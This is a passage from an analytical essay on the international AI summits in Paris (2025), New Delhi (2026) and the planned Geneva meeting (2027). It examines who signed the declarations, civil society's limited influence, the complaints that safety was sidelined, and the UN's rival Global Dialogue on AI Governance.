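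In the organisers' defence, France had done much of what the critics of Bletchley and Seoul had asked for. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that President Emmanuel Macron and his AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, opened the summit by stressing inclusivity and consensus. India co-chaired the summit, and work was one of its themes. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, warned there that AI could become an engine of inequality. The summit also produced Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the government events that matter are those that lead to "institutions, money, change and delivery", and he counted Current AI among those results. The foundation's backers include the governments of India, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile, which goes some way to meeting the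 South Korean groups' demand that poorer countries help to govern AI. But Google and Salesforce are also core partners, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the test would be who sat on the board.

Even Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), whose institutions had helped to run the consultation, were only partly satisfied. They wrote in *Civil Society* that it was meant in part to strengthen the legitimacy of the summit's results. But they thought civil society should act as a counterpower to states and companies, and they regretted that leaders used their speeches to promote their own national industries.

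### Who signed

The number of signatories varies with the date and the source. On 11 February the Élysée, the French president's office, published a list in its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) that numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so there were 57. A corrected list with the same date, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), drops the second Estonia and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries, or 60 signatories with the European Union and the African Union Commission. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed a figure of 61 countries to the Élysée on 12 February, and CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, but neither Élysée list supports that total. New America's figure of 60 countries matches the corrected list only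 if the two unions count as countries.

The first list also named 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the AI company Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had signed the civil society communique at Bletchley. Only the two unions remain in the corrected version, and its heading now reads "signatory countries". The Élysée attached no explanation to either document. If the first list was accurate, civil society groups and a company briefly had a status they had not had at Bletchley or Seoul.

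Fifty-eight countries signed the declaration, more than twice the 27 that had supported the ministers' statement in Seoul. They included all 27 EU members, China, India, Brazil and seven African states, but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

### The two refusals

The British government objected to the declaration's content. A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some "harder questions" on national security (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). Starmer's office also told Reuters that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. It said Britain was joining other initiatives and would keep working with France (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill).

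The complaint about governance has some merit, since the signatories mostly took note of work going on elsewhere. The complaint about security is less straightforward. A footnote restricts the Statement to civil uses of AI, but it also notes that the previous summits had done the same, and Britain had endorsed their texts. Unlike the Bletchley declaration, however, the Paris Statement did not warn of catastrophic harm from misuse, which is a security question even when no military is involved.

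The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that his government would not let American AI become a tool for censorship. He criticised the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and warned against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, an apparent reference to China. Hallam reads the speech as stating American reservations. CSIS adds that the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That would fit the administration's general outlook, but it is an inference about motive, since Vance did not give this reason in the speech as reported. The US endorsed the New Delhi text a year later.

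Neither the US nor the UK complained publicly about who had been consulted, and a better consultation would probably not have changed their minds. The Statement was still weaker without their signatures, because the US has jurisdiction over most of the leading AI developers. CSIS suggests that the size of the summit made consensus much harder. Size may have made it harder to agree on wording, but the sharpest disagreement, over regulation, was between the US and Europe, and both would have had seats in the small core group that the Oxford-led memo proposed.

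### The complaint that safety was sidelined

Other critics thought France had widened the agenda too far. Before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the British AI governance research centre GovAI, said a broader scope could bring in emerging AI powers such as India and make room for questions about sharing the benefits of AI, but could also dilute the series' original focus on safety. After the summit, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that Bletchley had at least implicitly taken seriously the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It noted that many experts consider this a potentially catastrophic threat. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Statement, which it considered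 vague and unambitious.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". AlgorithmWatch used the same phrase, with a question mark, in the headline of its commentary. The organisation wanted an alternative to huge general-purpose models controlled by a few companies, one of which is Anthropic.

The Statement itself is good evidence for the safety complaint. In its one paragraph on trust and safety, governments praised the first two summits, noted companies' voluntary commitments, and promised further work on information integrity and transparency. That paragraph contains none of the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready for Paris. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the same summit, but CSIS found that no company presented one there. The companies showed new products instead.

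Safety was still discussed in Paris. The first full edition of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report came out less than two weeks before the summit, and he spoke at several side events. But safety researchers, much like the rights groups, were holding lively discussions on the margins of a meeting whose text governments had already agreed.

The consultation suggests that the new participants and themes had not crowded safety out. Its best-supported idea was to keep AI under human control, and the report on the results lists potential loss of control as one of the reasons. Jeanmaire and colleagues found something similar after the summit, when they asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten measures drawn from the proposals of 61 people at an official side event.

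Survey respondents ranked legally binding "red lines" against high-risk or uncontrollable systems first, with an average score of 7.25 out of 10. Independent audits with penalties came second, at 6.52, and a strong role for civil society in governance came fifth, at 4.73. The survey was small and anonymous, and reached people mainly through civil society networks, so it is only a rough guide. Still, these organisations rated enforceable limits on AI above their own role in governance, and many of the safety researchers wanted such limits too. More people were able to argue for these limits in Paris than at either earlier summit, but the governments that controlled the declaration's text left the limits out.

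Holding regular summits came last in the survey, at 3.16. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the series so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

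## New Delhi, 2026: open doors, limited influence, and the plans for Geneva

The summits continued despite those doubts. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Commentators generally call it the first summit in the Global Majority, meaning the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. They don't count South Korea, an earlier host that is in Asia but belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies.

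The earlier summits were by invitation only, but anyone could attend the New Delhi summit. According to Hickok and colleagues, the Indian government set up working groups and expert groups in advance and accredited preparatory events run by other organisations. It also put civil society sessions on the main programme. The agenda had seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras". One was about trustworthy AI, and most of the others concerned access and development, such as skills, science, economic growth and "democratising" AI resources.

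Speakers also talked often about sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the data and AI systems it depends on. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) reported that President Macron warned countries against becoming mere data mines for foreign companies. Lacina Koné, who heads the pan-African body Smart Africa, said his organisation had been making the same point for five years.

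*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris, but does not explain how the organisers counted them. Devex estimated that 50,000 people came to the main venue, so the larger figure may include other sites or repeat visits. The comparison with Paris is misleading in any case, because many of those in New Delhi were members of the public looking for jobs or funding. Attendance also reflects how easy it was to get in, rather than who spoke or who was listening.

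The crowds also caused problems. Devex described queues and traffic so bad that some speakers missed their own panels. Opening the, summit to more people also pushed some of the discussion into invitation-only dinners in nearby hotels. Delegates said that some of the best conversations took place at these dinners, where campaigners, development workers and technologists were less likely to meet one another.

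### A declaration that almost anyone could sign

The number of endorsers kept growing after the summit. On 21 February there were 88, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 endorsers on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between 21 and 24 February.

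The embassy's list includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Twelve African states endorsed the text, compared with seven in Paris. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* put the Global South's share of the signatories at 75% and the Global North's at 35%, which cannot both be right because they add up to 110%. Of the 87 countries on the embassy's list, 47 (54%) are outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those 47 include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel.

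The text requires very little of these governments. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The governments mostly "take note" of initiatives such as a charter on access to AI resources and a platform for sharing successful uses of AI. They mention multistakeholder cooperation twice, but never human rights, privacy or civil society. The word "safety" is also missing, and the section on trust refers instead to security and "industry-led voluntary measures".

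This probably explains why the US and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, could accept the New Delhi declaration. The day after the leaders met, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration proposed no rules or regulator, so the US could endorse it without contradicting him. Global governance was the subject of one of Britain's complaints in Paris, and the New Delhi text contains even less about it than the Paris text did.

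### The case that New Delhi was progress

Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Devex that people with time and resources had dominated earlier efforts to set international standards, which tended to exclude experts from the Global South. A summit in India could help change that. Namya Mahajan, co-founder of an Indian education charity that sends parents teaching tips over WhatsApp, said the summit had moved closer to the communities that use AI most for development. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation was struck by how many young Indians she met in the corridors who were using AI to build businesses and social projects.

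Researchers and campaigners from poorer countries were also more visible on the programme. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, academics and human rights groups, worked with the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) at National Law University Delhi to bring almost 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to the city, according to GNI's *From Delhi to Geneva*.

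Poorer countries' priorities had more space in the summit's results than before. The declaration covers affordable access to AI, internet connectivity, and training for workers and officials. Organisations and governments also made a separate voluntary commitment to develop tests of how well AI systems work in under-represented languages, as described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Even Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, thought companies' promises to share data on how people use AI might help policymakers well beyond India.

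These are real gains for a government that wants cheaper computing power or a farmer who speaks a language that most models handle badly. But they mostly concern who gets to use AI, and South Korean groups had found the same weakness in the Seoul summit's idea of inclusion. Research ICT Africa, which took part in events around the New Delhi summit, concluded that the declaration had won wider support than its predecessors but that its governance commitments were "minimal and operationally thin". It also regretted that the middle powers, countries that are influential but not dominant, had formed no new coalition.

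### Shut out on the main day

Hickok and colleagues wrote that civil society was not allowed in on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Alanoca and Okolo report the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who welcomed the open registration but pointed out that civil society was excluded on the fourth day, when the main technology executives were present. That day was 19 February, when, according to the declaration, its participants "gathered in New Delhi" for the summit. Neither account gives the organisers' reason. Security is a possible reason, but it would not explain why executives could attend and no civil society delegation could.

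Nelson also objected to the dates, because the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. This made it harder for many people in East Asia and the Muslim world to attend an event meant to give their regions more of a voice. Nelson raised these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

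The best-known picture of the summit shows Modi on stage holding hands with technology executives, all men and mostly American. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Fortune (*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) that anyone who saw only the photo opportunities would think the event was exclusively about Silicon Valley's impact in India. He was partly defending the rest of the summit, which was more varied than the pictures suggested.

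The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, tried to measure that variety. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, its founder, Gupta (2026), described an analysis of the 793 public events on the programme. Central and state government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations another 35%. In what he called a "rough keyword analysis", Gupta also found that words such as "innovation", "scale" and "productivity" filled the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries.

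Gupta published these figures the day before the summit opened, so they describe only the planned programme. He gives no counts for the keywords, and he compares words across the whole agenda with words in the titles of its most prominent sessions. The organisers could also point out that the remaining quarter of the programme is almost 200 events, while Bletchley had eight roundtables on its first day.

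Gupta's more damaging observation is that executives had a CEO Roundtable and also featured in the Leaders' Plenary, while trade unionists, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no forum of similar standing. Two hundred panels do not make up for that if ministers are not there to hear them. Sinha, who drew on the same analysis, concluded that India, like France before it, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event. By that standard it had succeeded, with more than $200 billion of investment expected over two years.

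### Whether to go at all

Amnesty International went further than most critics. In its *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments*, Erika Guevara Rosas said that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights had been "woefully absent from the start", and called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protections. Some rights groups ran sessions in New Delhi, so her first point is too sweeping if it means they had no place there. It is fair as a comment on the results, because the declaration does not mention rights. Amnesty also criticized the host over an automated welfare system in the state of Telangana, which its own research had found excluded thousands of people from support, including food and housing.

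A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) asked in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* whether civil society should engage with it. Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, had herself been one of the few campaigners at the second day of the Bletchley summit. They argued that campaigns against the AI industry are most effective nationally, or locally in the case of data centres, and that summits might distract from them. They considered the summit's organisation opaque and the channels for taking part often "box-checking". They also warned that campaigners who attended might help to legitimise voluntary promises that let companies carry on as before.

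However, the paper also argued that summits can change what people talk about. Bletchley's focus on future catastrophes had provoked a debate about present harms, and the French theme of public interest AI had given critics an opening to discuss the market power of a few companies. New Delhi's talk of sovereignty and democratisation might give them another. The paper urged groups to question the slogans but did not call for a boycott. Groups could ask, for instance, whether "linguistic diversity" meant support for local models or just more customers for American ones.

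This position is sensible for a research institute with enough staff to both campaign at home and attend a summit. A small organisation in Nairobi or Lima may have to choose between the two, and it has a stronger case for staying away if the most it can hope for is a panel.

### The participation paradox

Hickok and colleagues, who work for GNI and CCG, call this problem a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak at sessions and panels but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They wrote that civil society had space in New Delhi, but on terms that were granted to it rather than negotiated.

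Both organisations had benefited from that space. They held two days of events during summit week, first a closed forum for researchers and civil society, then a larger meeting that also included companies and governments. Sarkar (2026), in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*, counted about 500 participants and 120 speakers. GNI and CCG have an interest in arguing for more participation because organising it is part of their work. But their access also makes the criticism more credible, since they had as good a chance as anyone to influence the summit and still found little connection between such discussions and its decisions.

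Their evidence is mainly about how the summit was organised. They do not trace which proposals governments accepted or rejected, which would be hard to do when hosts do not publish that information. The pattern is not especially paradoxical, because a host can easily add a panel but could lose a signature or an announcement by sharing control of the agenda. Governments can also argue that they alone should negotiate a text that they alone endorse. That argument justifies keeping the final decision, but not refusing to explain what happened to the contributions they asked for.

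The Indian government does not seem to have replied directly to these criticisms. Its official release, quoted in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, called the endorsements a "broad-based global consensus", and the newspaper reported that about 118 countries participated. Such wide participation is a good answer to the old complaint that too few states took part, but it does not address the complaint about people outside government.

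### What Switzerland has planned

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In New Delhi, Swiss ambassador Schneider said that his government had not yet chosen a focus and would develop one with everybody (Schneider 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). On 1 April he helped to moderate an invitation-only roundtable in Zurich, whose organisers also received 55 written submissions, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap*. On 6 May Swiss officials co-hosted an online workshop with GNI and CCG for more than 65 people from five regions.

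Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) sets out the proposals from that workshop. Participants wanted money for travel, help with visas, a formal role in setting the agenda, and a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines. They also suggested reviews between summits and some form of independent monitoring. Hickok and colleagues had pointed out that, without a secretariat to plan ahead, civil society has to react to each new host at short notice. The workshop participants did not ask for a "new bureaucracy", and some thought a simple tracker would be more achievable.

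On 12 August the Swiss government chose the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The table compares the requests with what Swiss officials had announced by mid-August.

| Request | Swiss plans |
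|---|---|
| Open consultations before the summit | "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations open to civil society |
| A formal role in setting the agenda | Government chose the theme and priorities; details still open |
| Money for travel and help with visas | Not mentioned in the August announcements |
| A public register of commitments | Not mentioned in the August announcements |
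| A clear procedure for choosing later hosts | None announced |

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the priorities as open enough to adapt to new developments, so the consultations could still affect the programme. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the summit's cost at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors' contributions "will not influence" its direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Outsiders will find that promise easier to check if the government publishes who paid and how much.

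Travel may matter more than any of this, because Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and many people from poorer countries need a visa to go there. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, said in July that participation by everyone, including developing countries, would be one of Switzerland's main concerns there. Without funding, groups that could reach New Delhi cheaply may be absent from Geneva.

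A register would also need commitments that someone can check. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul were documents with a publication deadline, so watchdogs could count how many companies had published them. It is much harder to judge whether a government has kept its word when it has only taken note of a voluntary charter.

It is also unclear who will host after Switzerland. The Swiss president said in New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates was set to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). But at the May workshop, Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan had expressed interest.

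### The UN's rival claim

The United Nations' own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member state may attend, so no host can leave one out. Accredited companies, universities and civil society organisations can also take part, but individuals cannot attend in a personal capacity (eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the forum "gives every country a seat at the table" (ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)).

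Most countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. On the second day, Chima (2026) spoke for an international network of digital rights groups in the high-level governmental segment (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*). Such groups could not attend on the equivalent day in New Delhi.

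The Dialogue has a stronger claim than the summits to input legitimacy, at least among states. Its output is modest so far. The co-chairs published a non-binding summary of the discussions, whose recurring themes included human rights and the protection of children. Civil society groups were not fully satisfied. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* records their call for meaningful participation in building poorer countries' capacity to govern AI.

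The summits still attract the people who build the technology. Deshmukh and colleagues note that the chief executives who attend them studiously ignore other international forums. Swiss officials say they want to avoid duplicating the UN's work, but they will have little time to adjust their plans after the second Dialogue, which is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.
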